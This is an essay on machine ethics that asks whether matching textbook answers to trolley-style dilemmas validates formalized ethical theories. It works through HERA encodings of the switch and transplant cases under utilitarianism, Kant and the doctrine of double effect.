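# Does Reproducing the Textbook Answers to Moral Dilemmas Validate a Formalized Ethical Theory?

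## Formalized ethical theories and how they are tested

Machine ethics combines computer science, robotics and philosophy. Its researchers design programs and robots that take moral considerations into account when they choose or assess an action. In one long-standing branch of the field, researchers rewrite an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism, as rules precise enough for a program to compute a verdict. The result is a formalized ethical theory. Its verdict on an action is usually "permissible" or "forbidden", and sometimes "not applicable", when there is nothing for the rules to evaluate.

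Anyone who builds a program that applies a formalized ethical theory has to show that it works correctly. Very often the builder runs it on a well-known thought experiment, such as the runaway trolley, and checks that the output matches what textbooks report for that theory. This resembles an ordinary software test with a known right answer, except that the builder also writes the description of the trolley case that goes into the program.

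### Theory, formula and encoding

A formalized ethical theory has three layers. The first is the theory in prose, as a philosopher would state it. The second is the principle formula, a general rule for when an action is permissible, which stays the same for every case. The third is the case encoding, a formal description of one situation. It specifies which actions are open to the agent, what each would cause, what the agent intends, and how good or bad the outcomes are. A module is the part of a program that implements one theory. It applies the principle formula to the case encoding and returns a verdict.

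The trolley case under utilitarianism is perhaps the simplest example. In prose, the theory requires the action with the best overall consequences. *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots* (Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, 2017) turns this into a formula that permits an option exactly when no alternative has a higher total utility. It assigns −1 to the death of the one person on the side track and −5 to the deaths of the five on the main track, or +1 and +5 if those deaths do not happen. Throwing the switch then scores −1 + 5 = 4 and leaving it alone scores 1 − 5 = −4, so the formula permits the first and forbids the second.

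Neither utilitarianism nor the trolley story specifies whether an avoided death should earn points of its own, so the encoder is free to choose. The choice is harmless here, because without the positive numbers the totals are −1 for throwing the switch and −5 for doing nothing, and throwing the switch still wins. Such choices cause more problems in theories whose rules mention causes and intentions, since the encoder has to decide what counts as a cause and what the agent intends.

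Some interpretation is unavoidable. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, a survey of the field, Tolmeijer et al. (2020) point out that people seldom state moral knowledge in a structured or detailed way for concrete cases, so whoever translates it into a program risks losing or misrepresenting part of it. Dennis, Slavkovik and Quan (2026) observe in *Benchmarking Machine Ethics* that philosophers' descriptions of dilemmas also leave out a lot of context and presume that the reader knows which features matter. Human readers fill these gaps without noticing, but an encoder has to fill them deliberately and in writing.

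A wrong verdict therefore does not show which layer contains the mistake. There may also be a mistake when the verdict is right, because a faulty formula and a convenient encoding can together produce the textbook answer.

### Three theories and three cases

Utilitarianism is the best-known theory that judges actions by their consequences. Under it, an action is right if no available alternative would produce more overall well-being, with everyone's well-being counting equally. The agent's intentions, and whether a harm is a means or a side effect, matter only if they affect the results.

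Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity is one version of the categorical imperative, the supreme moral principle in his ethics. It requires people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because people can use others as a means without doing wrong, as when a passenger uses a taxi driver to get home.

The doctrine of double effect permits an agent to cause harm as an unintended side effect of pursuing something good, provided that the act is not wrong in itself and the good is important enough to justify the harm. It does not permit harm as a means to that good.

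Three standard cases recur in discussions of these theories. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a man off a bridge into its path. In the transplant case, a surgeon has five patients who will die without new organs and could save them by killing one healthy person and transplanting that person's organs. *MoralityGym* (2026), which presents a benchmark for moral decision-making in artificial agents, traces the trolley problem to Philippa Foot's analysis of double effect and its later refinement to Judith Jarvis Thomson.

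The textbook answers to whether one may throw the switch, push the man or take the organs are as follows.

| Case | Utilitarianism | Kant's formula of humanity | Doctrine of double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |
| Footbridge | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Transplant | Permissible | Forbidden | Forbidden |

On the bare facts of each story, utilitarianism makes the action a duty, which is stronger than "permissible". Philosophers dispute some of the entries, and Kant's answer on the switch is probably the least secure. The last two columns are also identical, so a module that reproduces "permissible, forbidden, forbidden" could be a rendering of either Kant or double effect, and these three verdicts alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

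### HERA

The formula and numbers in the trolley example come from HERA (Hybrid Ethical Reasoning Agents), a software library from the University of Freiburg and the Danish Technical University. The user encodes a situation once, and a model checker (a program that tests whether a formula holds in a formal model) applies each principle to that encoding and returns a verdict, along with the conditions that the action meets or violates. The 2017 version has modules for utilitarianism, double effect, a principle against doing harm, and a Pareto principle, which rules out an option if some alternative is better in at least one respect and worse in none. Lindner and Bentzen published work on Kant's categorical imperative the following year. Lindner and colleagues suggest that when the modules disagree, a robot can signal uncertainty, hesitate, or ask a human. They acknowledge as a limitation that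 someone has to engineer every encoding by hand.

HERA's shared encoding makes the theories easy to compare, but it also means that one decision by whoever encodes the situation can change several verdicts at once. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) instead starts from the premise that each theory needs its own representation of the situation, with numerical values for utilitarianism and duties for deontology, the family of duty-based theories that includes Kant's.

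### Four meanings of "validation"

Researchers who report that they have validated a moral program may be making any of four claims, and evidence for one may provide no support for another.

The narrowest claim is that the code computes its formula correctly, and computer science offers machine ethics strong tools for checking this. *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation* (2025) describes how Louise Dennis and co-workers rebuilt a robot's "consequence engine", which predicts the outcome of each possible action and picks the most ethical one, so that they could verify it with a model checker. One property they proved concerns a robot that is supposed to stop a person from falling into a hole. If the robot selects an action after which it predicts that the person will have fallen in, it predicts the same for every other action it could have taken. Such a proof covers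 every run of the modelled system, which no set of examples can do. But it assumes that the specification is right, as Tolmeijer et al. stress. A program could therefore pass verification even if its specification misrepresents Kant's theory.

A formalization has fidelity if it captures the theory it is named after, whether or not that theory is true. For example, a utilitarian and a Kantian can agree that a module represents Kant's theory well while still disagreeing about ethics.

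A third claim would be that the theory is morally right. Dilemmas give weak support for this, because nobody has an independent list of correct answers. In a summary of the paper *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, the Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that a benchmark needs a ground truth, and that a thought experiment supplies at best a sociological fact about which outcomes people say they prefer. The objection is serious, but it has less force against a test of fidelity. Checking a utilitarian module requires knowing what utilitarianism implies about pushing the man off the bridge, which in the simplest cases is much easier to establish than whether pushing him is right.

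Finally, validation may mean showing that the system is fit for use. The textbook dilemmas are nearly irrelevant to that. Tolmeijer et al. remark that runaway trolleys are exceedingly rare and that people largely agree about decent behaviour in most everyday matters. Dennis and colleagues argue that people who deploy such systems want to know whether a household robot will interrupt its task to keep a child from falling down the stairs.

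Researchers do not always distinguish these claims. In the "ethical Turing test", which Michael and Susan Anderson proposed, a machine passes if a significant number of its answers match those an ethicist gives to the same dilemmas. Dennis and colleagues list it among the ways of checking how well a program implements a particular theory. It can serve that purpose if the ethicist says what the theory requires. But the test's description suggests that the ethicist says what one ought to do, in which case agreement bears on whether the machine's answers are morally correct and may not show whether it implements the theory faithfully. For example, a program that implemented utilitarianism perfectly would fail if the ethicist were a Kantian.

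Reproducing the textbook answers validates a formalized theory only to the extent that it shows the formalization is faithful to the original theory. Proofs about code and opinion surveys about trolley problems cannot show this.

### What builders do in practice

Dilemmas are the closest thing the field has to a standard test. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (Nallur, 2020) reports that many implementers use them as a "validation proxy": if the program resolves the dilemma in a particular way, they consider the implementation a success. According to Nallur, simulating dilemmas is the most popular method of evaluation, and the trolley problem is the most popular dilemma. The few others in common use involve a care robot that lies to get its patient to exercise, a robot sent into a burning room to save an object of uncertain value, and a machine that does not know whether it ought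 to bake a cake or kill someone. Nallur records the objection that such a set may reflect the biases of the technologists who use it, but expects the practice to continue because engineers feel a need for objective tests and nobody has offered them another.

Many systems are tested even less. Of the ten implementations in Nallur's comparison table, five had simulations, three had user studies, and four had neither. Tolmeijer et al. found in the same year that over half of the authors they surveyed offered no evaluation or only an informal one, by which they mean a few example scenarios or a statement that the results looked reasonable. About half of the rest tested their systems against an outside standard, and the other half gave a formal proof.

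Little had changed by 2025. In *Computational Machine Ethics*, Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025) found no standard metric or accepted method of evaluation, and many researchers devised their own criteria. Researchers who run experiments typically design the scenarios themselves, and if the program follows a philosophical theory, they discuss the results qualitatively in light of that theory. Nearly 50% of the top-down papers in the sample, which start from explicit principles, had no evaluation of any kind. The percentage is a rough guide because the sample is meant to be representative, not exhaustive, but it concerns the kind of work in which formalized theories appear.

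The surveys differ even on what counts as an evaluation. Lindner and colleagues describe their evaluation of HERA as a demonstration by example, using the trolley problem, an overloaded boat and a lying care robot. Nallur credits HERA with both simulations and user studies, whereas Tolmeijer et al. list the group's 2017 work under "None".

In 2026 Dennis and colleagues described the field as still "characterised by toy examples" and lacking agreed standards for comparing systems. Dennis also co-wrote the planning paper by Kolker and colleagues. Its abstract presents the method as validated by one case from the literature, about whether a diabetic may steal insulin to stay alive. Some researchers have tried to assemble shared collections of cases, but Dennis and colleagues know of none used outside the team that made it. One early collection consists of stories in ordinary language, with no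 version that a program could read. Even if everyone adopted it, each team would have to write its own encodings, so the people whose module is being tested would still control the layer with the most room for adjustment.

### The circularity charge

Programmers do make adjustments of this sort. One robot in Nallur's review follows Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics by attaching a penalty to any predicted state that breaks one of them. Its programmers had to code these penalties carefully "to ensure that the robot chose correctly", and a small coding error could have reversed its priorities. This is ordinary engineering, but it becomes a problem when someone offers the robot's correct choice as evidence that the formalization was sound.

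Suppose a researcher writes a module for Kant's formula of humanity and tests it on the footbridge case. The textbook answer is "forbidden", but the module returns "permissible". She looks for the fault and notices that her encoding treats the man's death as a side effect of stopping the trolley. That seems wrong to her, so she marks his death as part of the plan and runs the module again. Now it returns "forbidden", and she reports that her formalization agrees with Kant on the footbridge. Each step was reasonable, and the second encoding may well be better than the first. But she used the textbook answer to choose the encoding, so the module's agreement with that answer is not independent evidence for her formalization.

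## Where the textbook answers come from

The researcher in that example assumed that Kant forbids pushing the man off the footbridge. Kant died in 1804 and never discussed the case, so she got that answer from someone else.

Textbook answers come from four kinds of source. The theory's author worked out some of them. Others follow from the theory's definition, so anyone can derive them. A third kind comes from later applications to cases the author never considered, and philosophers disagree about these. The rest are judgements that most people already share and that philosophers use the theory to explain. A module that departs from an answer the theory's author derived probably contains a mistake, but a departure from a contested application may only show that the module's builder sided with philosophers who reject that answer.

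### Verdicts from the author or the definition

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant uses the formula of humanity to argue that a man may not borrow money on a promise he knows he cannot keep, or kill himself to escape his misery. In his view, the borrower uses the lender for a purpose the lender could not agree to, and the man who kills himself uses his own person merely as a means of keeping his condition bearable until he dies. These are probably the best test cases for a Kant module, because Kant supplied both the verdicts and the reasoning. Lindner and Bentzen take up such examples in their formalization. But some present-day Kantians reject a blanket ban on suicide, and Kant himself, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), left open whether a man with rabies does wrong if he kills himself before he can harm others.

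The act-utilitarian answer doesn't depend on such an authority. The philosopher Frances Kamm explains in *Who Turned the Trolley?* (2013) that opponents of act consequentialism, the wider family that includes act utilitarianism, cite the transplant case against it. In her version, the survival of the five is by assumption the greater good, and each of them equals the healthy person in every morally relevant respect. Given those assumptions, the verdict follows by simple arithmetic. Utilitarians who dislike it usually change the case by questioning the assumptions, for example by pointing out that frightened patients would avoid hospitals. Others switch to a different theory, rule utilitarianism, which judges an act by the rules that would do the most good if people generally accepted them. Neither group thereby denies that act utilitarianism permits the killing in the story as told. If an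 act-utilitarian module forbids it on an encoding that contains only the facts in the story, somebody has made a mistake.

### Foot's tram driver

The trolley problem comes from an article about abortion, Foot's (1967) *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. *Thought experiment 10* (Edmonds, 2025) notes that it appeared in the year the United Kingdom legalised abortion. Foot examines a doctrine that Catholics used to permit a hysterectomy that kills the fetus while forbidding an operation that crushes its skull. To explain the doctrine's appeal, she compares two cases. In the first, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one track to another, with five men working on one and one man on the other. In the second, a judge can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. In both cases, one death would save five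 people. Foot thinks we would say "without hesitation" that the driver should steer towards the one man, but that most of us would be appalled by the framing. The doctrine accounts for the difference because the driver only foresees the one man's death, while the judge needs the innocent man to die in order to save the hostages.

Foot had once found such arguments conclusive, but here she replaces them with a distinction between negative duties, such as not injuring people, and positive duties, such as helping them. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should injure as few people as possible. The judge would have to injure one person to help five, and the duty not to injure is generally stricter. Foot then describes a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, who cannot be moved.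 His death would be a side effect and of no use to anyone, so double effect gives no obvious reason to object, but Foot still thinks making the gas would be wrong.

Foot therefore started from the verdict about the driver and asked which principle explained it best, rather than deriving the verdict from double effect. As she defines the doctrine, it is only that it is *sometimes* permissible to bring about as a side effect what one may not directly intend, which does not entail that the driver may steer towards the one man. Anyone formalizing the doctrine has to specify how much good is enough to justify the harm, and someone who already knows the accepted answer can easily choose a threshold that produces it.

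Later accounts have attached other theories to the case. Women in Parenthesis (2020) notes in a worksheet that people usually use the trolley problem to introduce consequentialism, although Foot's subject was double effect. Andrade (2019) writes in *Medical ethics and the trolley problem* that Foot discussed it as a way to test intuitions about double effect, Kantian principles and utilitarianism. Foot never names Kant in her article, so it cannot be the source of a Kantian answer.

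### Thomson's bystander

In Foot's article, the driver steers the trolley and there is no footbridge. Judith Jarvis Thomson introduced the footbridge in 1976 and added the bystander at the switch in *The Trolley Problem* (1985). Her evidence for most of the verdicts is an informal poll, in which everybody she asked said that the driver may turn the trolley, the surgeon may not operate, and nobody may push the man off the bridge. She is more cautious about the bystander and offers only "my own feeling" that he may throw the switch. This verdict matters to her because it undermines Foot's solution. A bystander who does nothing lets five people die but does not kill them, so Foot's ranking of duties seems to forbid him from killing one person to save them.

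Thomson withdrew this verdict in a 2008 paper, "Turning the Trolley". Kamm reports that her argument adds a third option, in which the bystander can turn the trolley onto himself. Thomson holds that someone who wants to do a good deed, and can make the necessary sacrifice himself, may not force it on another person. Morality does not require the bystander to give up his life, so if he is unwilling, he should let the five die. She thinks that even when he cannot turn the trolley onto himself, he may not force on the workman a sacrifice he would refuse to make. She suggests that people approve of throwing the switch because it seems a less drastic assault than pushing someone.

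Kamm rejects the argument. Suppose somebody could shield the five, knowing that the trolley would bounce off the shield and kill another person. Kamm thinks this is permissible even for someone who would not put up the shield if the trolley would bounce towards him. The article *Thomson's Trolley Problem* also concludes that Thomson's revised view is mistaken. Her change of mind has nevertheless reached the textbooks. A chapter summary from Oxford University Press presents the three-option argument to students and concludes that, if the bystander may not turn the trolley, there is no trolley problem to solve.

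None of this affects what utilitarianism implies. But if a module's verdict that flipping the switch is "permissible" rests only on common opinion, its builder should know that Thomson, who introduced the bystander case, came to think that opinion wrong. The builder should also specify whether the agent is a bystander or the driver, because Thomson still thought the driver may turn the trolley. An encoding that mentions only "the agent" cannot represent this difference.

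### Kant on the trolley

Thomson also tries out a Kantian explanation in her 1985 paper. She quotes the formula of humanity and observes that the surgeon uses the young man's body, whereas the bystander does not seem to use the workman. To make "use" more precise, she proposes that the agent uses the one to save the five only if the agent could not have saved them had the one ceased to exist just beforehand. The surgeon would have no organs to transplant without the young man, but the bystander could still save the five by turning the trolley if the workman were not there.

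In the footbridge case, nothing but the man is heavy enough to stop the trolley, so the condition forbids pushing him. This completes the textbook column for Kant: permissible, forbidden, forbidden. The condition also looks easy to program, but Thomson calls it "overly simple" and later abandons it. She agrees with the philosopher Nancy Davis that Kant's idea differs from the common-sense notion of using a person. A module built on this condition could match all three answers while implementing a proposal that Thomson made and then rejected as an explanation of them.

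Kantians have a reason to doubt the switch verdict in particular. Kant objects to the false promise because the lender could not agree to it. The workman has not agreed to die, and Thomson remarks that the bystander volunteers the man's life for him. If possible consent determines whether an agent treats someone merely as a means, Kantians have to settle what the workman could agree to before they judge the case. The verdict "forbidden" is more secure in the transplant case, because the surgeon uses the young man's body despite his refusal.

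### The Loop case and triple effect

Thomson abandoned the Kantian explanation because of a variant in which the side track curves round and rejoins the main track beyond the five. The man on the side track is heavy enough to stop the trolley. If he were not there, it would run round the loop and kill the five from the other direction. The agent therefore needs the man on the track just as the surgeon needs the young man. Thomson thinks that the agent may still turn the trolley, since an extra bit of track can hardly make a major moral difference, though she reports that some people feel more uneasy about it.

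The doctrine of double effect has the same problem. Liao (2008) explains in *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* that the five survive only because the trolley hits the man, so an agent who turns the trolley seems to intend the collision. The doctrine then forbids turning it, which seems permissible to Thomson, who concluded that philosophers should give up the doctrine.

Kamm proposed an amendment, the doctrine of triple effect, which distinguishes doing something *in order that* an effect will occur from doing it *because* the effect will occur. In her example, a host wants to have fun at a party but would not hold it if she had to clean up alone. She expects her guests to feel indebted and help, and she gives the party because they will, but not in order to make them feel indebted. Kamm describes Loop similarly. The agent turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five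 from the front. This creates a new threat from behind, and the agent goes ahead because the man's body will remove that threat. If the trolley were about to jump over the man, the agent need not be willing to give it an extra push so that it hit him. Kamm infers that the agent does not intend to hit him, and so may turn the trolley.

Liao finds it implausible that anyone in Loop aims only to prevent a collision from the front. The agent wants to stop the trolley from hitting the five at all, and the man's body is a means to that. Liao also does not accept that intending a result requires a willingness to pursue it by other means. Suppose a party guest passes his enemy a tray of nuts, at the enemy's request, because he knows the enemy has a deadly allergy to them. The guest intends to kill him even if he would do nothing further if the enemy declined the nuts.

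Defenders of double effect also have to decide what counts as intended in the footbridge case. *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010) defends the doctrine and adopts a distinction like Kamm's. It defines an effect as intended if and only if it is the person's end or she believes it belongs to the causal sequence leading to her end. Read literally, this definition may leave the man's death unintended, because his body stops the trolley whether or not he dies. Foot had already raised this difficulty with an example in which cavers trapped behind a fat man might claim that they only wanted to blast him out of the way. She thought defenders of double effect would rightly reject this excuse but would struggle to explain where to draw the line.

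Loop is a more revealing test than the switch or the footbridge because standard double effect conflicts with a common intuition about the case. A module for the standard doctrine should forbid turning the trolley in Loop. If it returns "permissible", the builder may have implemented triple effect or adjusted the module to fit popular opinion. The test is informative only if the builder says beforehand which doctrine the module represents.

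### LaCroix's objection

A more general objection is that nobody should use these cases as tests. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, calls it a "category mistake" to treat a moral dilemma as a benchmark, meaning a dataset with a measure of performance on it. His main example is the Moral Machine, an online game that collected nearly 40 million data points on whom a self-driving car should spare. Some of its creators proposed using the data to automate such decisions. LaCroix replies that agreement with the data shows only how closely a program follows average opinion.

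LaCroix also argues that philosophers design dilemmas for another purpose, to explain people's intuitions. They vary a case until the intuitions change, then look for the feature that explains the change. The result is a conditional claim that if people have certain intuitions, a particular principle explains why. It does not establish that the intuitions are correct, and LaCroix maintains that dilemmas are designed to have no right answer.

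He leaves some room for dilemmas in machine ethics. He says any such proxy should represent what researchers want to measure, and that they should know what they are measuring. He concedes that survey answers may be the right data for someone who wants to measure social acceptability. In a footnote he adds that if philosophers had established a utility calculus as the correct moral theory, researchers could use dilemmas to validate programs.

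LaCroix's argument is convincing against anyone who uses dilemmas to score how moral a system is, but most of it does not apply to a test of fidelity. His own footnote helps to show why. Once somebody specifies a utility calculus and the facts of the case, the dilemma has an answer, whether or not the calculus is the correct moral theory. Kamm's description of how philosophers work also separates what a theory implies from whether it is correct. They construct artificial cases where theories disagree about whether an act is permissible, then use intuition to judge which theory's implication is correct. LaCroix's doubts concern the use of intuition, which a fidelity test does not need because it checks only what the theory implies.

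The objection is stronger when the answer a theory supposedly implies comes from common intuition instead. If a builder sets the threshold in a double-effect formula so that it permits throwing the switch, the match shows only that the module gives the answer most people would give. Kant's theory has no agreed implication for the switch case, so a match there shows consistency with one reading of Kant.

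The table gives the source of each verdict and the kind of authority behind it.

| Theory | Case | Verdict | Source | Kind of authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kant | False promise | Forbidden | Kant's *Groundwork* | Derived by the author |
| Kant | Suicide to escape misery | Forbidden | Kant's *Groundwork* | Derived by the author; some Kantians dispute how far the ban extends |
| Act utilitarianism | Switch, footbridge, transplant | Permissible, and a duty | The theory's definition; Kamm on the transplant | Direct consequence of the definition |
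| Kant | Switch | Permissible | Later readers; Thomson tries the argument and drops it | Later, contested application |
| Kant | Footbridge, transplant | Forbidden | Later readers; Thomson on the transplant | Later application, more secure on the transplant |
| Double effect | Switch | Permissible | Foot for the driver; Thomson for the bystander, withdrawn in 2008 | Common intuition that philosophers use the theory to explain |
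| Double effect | Footbridge, transplant | Forbidden | Thomson; Foot on killing for spare parts | Common intuition that philosophers use the theory to explain; the footbridge depends on what counts as intended |
| Double effect | Loop | Forbidden | Liao, following Thomson | Consequence of the standard doctrine, against a common intuition |
| Triple effect | Loop | Permissible | Kamm; Liao disagrees | Contested amendment that Kamm proposed to fit the intuition |

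## The choices in an encoding that decide the verdict

Defenders of double effect generally hold that it forbids the transplant. But a module for double effect can permit or forbid the transplant depending on one line of the case encoding. That line is a free choice, because neither the theory nor the story of the case settles it. To find such choices, someone has to write out the full encoding, change it one line at a time and see which changes flip the verdict.

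HERA suits this exercise because Lindner and colleagues published its definitions along with several complete encodings. The University of Edinburgh course materials *Machine Ethics Part II* direct students to a public repository with Python and Prolog versions of the library, but the calculations are short enough to do on paper.

### HERA's definitions

HERA represents a situation as a causal agency model, M = (A, C, F, I, u, W). The six parts are:

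- A, the actions, including an explicit action for refraining;
- C, the consequences, each of which is either true or false;
- F, the structural equations, which specify what each consequence depends on;
- I, the things the agent intends under each action;
- u, a whole number for how good or bad each action and consequence is, with a separate number, if the encoder wants one, for a consequence that does not happen;
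- W, the options, each of which consists of performing exactly one action.

Once the agent takes an option, the equations determine every consequence. Circular equations are not allowed, so an event cannot help to cause itself.

HERA's notion of cause is the but-for cause. The notation M, w ⊨ φ means that φ holds in model M when the agent takes option w, and y ⇝ φ means that y is a but-for cause of φ:

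> y ⇝ φ if and only if M, w ⊨ y ∧ φ and M[¬y], w ⊨ ¬φ

Here M[¬y] is the same model after an intervention that makes y false by overriding y's equation and leaving the others in place. In words, y and φ both occur, and φ would not have occurred without y. Anything the action causes in this sense is a "direct consequence" of it, even if it is several steps down the causal chain.

The utilitarian rule compares totals. If cons(w) contains everything that holds under option w, including the bad things that do not happen, then:

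> w is permissible if and only if u(cons(w)) ≥ u(cons(w′)) for every available option w′

Under double effect, an action a is permissible only if it meets all five conditions. Here c and d stand for direct consequences of a, and cons(a) stands for all of its direct consequences together.

| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Act | u(a) ≥ 0 | The act itself is good or neutral. |
| Intention | for every c: I(c) → u(c) ≥ 0 | The agent intends nothing bad. |
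| Aim | for some c: I(c) ∧ u(c) > 0 | The agent intends something good. |
| Means | for no c and d: c ⇝ d ∧ u(c) < 0 ∧ u(d) > 0 | Nothing bad is a but-for cause of anything good. |
| Proportion | u(cons(a)) > 0 | The direct consequences are good on balance. |

### The switch case in numbers

With readable names in place of HERA's letters, the published encoding of the switch case has two equations:

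```
one_dies := throw_switch
five_die := not throw_switch
```

The agent intends to throw the switch and to save the five. With the values from the earlier trolley example, throwing the switch scores 4 and refraining scores −4, so the utilitarian rule permits only throwing it.

Throwing the switch also meets the five double-effect conditions, provided the act itself counts as neutral. The agent intends the survival of the five, worth +5, and nothing bad, which satisfies the intention and aim conditions. The means condition holds because the death of the man on the side track is not a but-for cause of the rescue. If the agent threw the switch and the man survived, the five would still live, since their fate depends only on the switch. The direct consequences add up to 4, which satisfies the proportion condition.

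Assigning points to avoided deaths makes no difference to the utilitarian verdict, but it decides the verdict under double effect. If only deaths have values, the survival of the five is worth 0. The agent then intends nothing good, and the direct consequences add up to −1, so throwing the switch fails both the aim and the proportion conditions. A rescue surely counts as a good, so an encoder has good reason to give it a positive value.

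The verdict on doing nothing is even less settled. Lindner and colleagues call it permissible under double effect in their discussion, but they list it as "not applicable" in their results because refraining has no direct consequences in their model. The aim condition, applied literally, would forbid it, since someone who refrains brings about nothing good that they intend.

### One line in the transplant case

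The same conventions extend to the transplant case. The surgeon can operate or refrain. The donor's death is worth −1 and his survival +1, and the figures for the five patients are again −5 and +5. The operation itself and the availability of the organs are both worth 0. The surgeon intends to operate and to save the five. Encoding A has three equations:

```
donor_dies := operate
organs     := operate
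five_die   := not organs
```

Suppose the surgeon operates and the donor survives. The availability of the organs depends only on the operation, so the five still live. The donor's death is therefore not a but-for cause of the rescue, and the means condition holds. The other conditions hold as they did for the switch, with the same total of 4, so double effect permits the operation.

Encoding B changes the second line:

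```
organs     := donor_dies
```

Now if the donor survives, there are no organs to transplant and the five die. His death has become a but-for cause of the rescue, which violates the means condition, so double effect forbids the operation.

In both encodings, operating leads to a dead donor, available organs and five survivors, and refraining leads to the reverse. The utilitarian totals are 4 for operating and −4 for refraining. The encodings differ only in what would happen if the surgeon operated and the donor lived, a possibility the story does not mention.

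Encoding B gives the textbook answer but is arguably less accurate than Encoding A. *Double effect donation or bodily respect?*, an article about people who volunteer to donate organs they cannot live without, points out that the recipient is no more likely to survive if the donor dies straight after the removal. Charles Camosy and Joseph Vukov, whose paper the article answers, illustrate this with an example adapted from the film *John Q.* A healthy father gives his heart to his son, and then another heart unexpectedly arrives. Machines support the father until surgeons can give him the new heart, so he lives and the son is still saved, as Encoding A predicts. Encoding B would be accurate if the surgeon could take organs only from a corpse and first killed the donor by some other method, but in the usual version removing the organs kills him.

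A third encoding avoids the question by using one variable for the whole event. If `lethal_removal` is worth −1 and the rescue depends on it, the means condition fails and double effect forbids the operation. *Love and Double Effect* describes the transplant in roughly this way, with the surgeon deliberately inflicting "lethal harm" as a means to a good purpose. That phrase covers both the cutting and the death, so it does not specify which one the rescue requires.

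### The closeness problem

Philosophers call the difficulty behind these encodings the closeness problem. The surgeon certainly intends to remove the organs, but it is less clear whether he also intends the death that is bound to follow or only foresees it. Foot's cavers rely on the same distinction when they claim that they only wanted to blast the fat man out of the way. Delaney, in *Two Cheers for "Closeness"*, describes a common worry that what looks like an intended bad effect may be an intended neutral effect closely connected to a bad effect that the agent merely foresees. Encoding A has this structure, with the organs as a neutral effect on one branch and the death on another.

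If such redescriptions always work, double effect forbids very little. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp 1993) discusses an example from the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in which a terror bomber kills civilians to demoralize the enemy but only needs them to seem dead until the war ends. *Plans and their Accomplishment* describes a man hired to kill the first mammal he sees in a zoo, who shoots the zookeeper and argues that he only intended to kill a mammal.

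Some philosophers accept the narrow account of intention. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) explains that followers of Thomas Aquinas hold that a person who can stop an attacker only with a flame-thrower may intend to incapacitate him while foreseeing that he will die. A test that the physician Daniel Sulmasy devised for end-of-life care gives a similar result for the transplant. According to *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions*, he suggests imagining that the patient does not die and considering whether one would feel one had failed. A surgeon whose five patients were healthy and whose donor was still alive would presumably not feel that way. Both approaches favour Encoding A, which permits the operation unless some other condition forbids it.

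The traditional reply is that a harm very close to what someone intends counts as intended too. An encoder can represent this by adding `donor_dies` to the surgeon's intentions in Encoding A, without changing any causal links. The intention condition then fails and double effect forbids the operation. But this reply needs a criterion of closeness, a notion Fischer and colleagues call obscure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* concludes that no clear resolution has emerged.

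Warren Quinn tried to avoid the problem of closeness by replacing intended harm with "direct agency". An agent harms someone directly if he deliberately involves that person in something because doing so serves his purpose, and the involvement contributes to the harm. The surgeon does this to the donor whether or not he intends the death. Fischer and colleagues object with the story of Jack, who wants to ask Mary out and lies to Sam to get him out of the library. A drunk driver kills Sam on the way to the coffeehouse that Jack recommended. Jack meets Quinn's definition, although he is hardly the kind of agent that double effect is supposed to condemn. Quinn's definition would exclude Jack if it required the harm to come from the same aspect of the involvement that served his purpose. But it would then also exclude the terror bomber, who needed the civilians only to seem dead, so the problem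 of closeness would return.

Quinn's proposal would also need a different principle formula. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their models do not explicitly represent the people an action affects, so a formula cannot determine whom the surgeon has involved. (Lindner and Bentzen's later module for Kant has two readings of treating someone as a means.) Quinn thinks direct agency can be justified, but only by a greater benefit than indirect agency requires. A programmer would therefore have to decide how much greater, and set the figure high enough that saving five lives does not justify taking one.

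*Double effect donation or bodily respect?* accepts that neither donor nor surgeon need intend the death, but holds that cutting out a vital organ is wrong in itself when the surgeon foresees lethal harm and no benefit to the donor's health. In HERA, this means giving `operate` a negative value, which violates the act condition under both Encoding A and Encoding B. In *Extracting Reasons for Moral Judgments Under Various Ethical Principles*, Lindner and Möllney describe the same adjustment for HERA's "deontological principle", which permits any act that is not bad in itself. Many textbooks report that deontology forbids pulling the lever, but Lindner and Möllney's module permits it because they treat pulling as neutral. They explain that a negative value for pulling would reproduce the textbook answer, and that a modeller could justify it by regarding the pull and the killing as the same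 thing. They conclude that a moral judgment depends on how someone models the situation as well as on the principle.

An older statement of double effect could forbid the transplant in another way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the *New Catholic Encyclopedia* requires the good effect to follow from the act "at least as immediately" as the bad one. If that means counting causal steps, it rules out the operation even in Encoding A, where the death is one step from the operation and the rescue is two. But an encoder could make the operation permissible again by dropping the organs variable and writing `five_die := not operate`. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* explains its requirement as a ban on producing the good effect through the bad one, which is closer to HERA's means condition.

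Stuchlik (2021), in *The Closeness Problem*, argues that philosophers have exaggerated the problem of closeness and that double effect needs no criterion of closeness. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* distinguishes several versions of the objection and argues that the strongest may be a dilemma that combines two of them, which remains unsolved. A builder who encodes the transplant therefore has to take a side in this dispute.

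People may also favor one verdict without noticing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments by Joshua Knobe in which people were more likely to call a result intentional if they disapproved of it. It gives the example of an agent who turns a trolley onto a workman to spare a rare wildflower. Someone who thinks that this agent intended the workman's death, but that a bystander who turns the trolley to save five people did not, may be letting the moral verdict shape the description. An encoder who already believes that the transplant is wrong may likewise find it obvious that the surgeon intends the death. Her encoding would then depend on the textbook answer even if she had never run the module.

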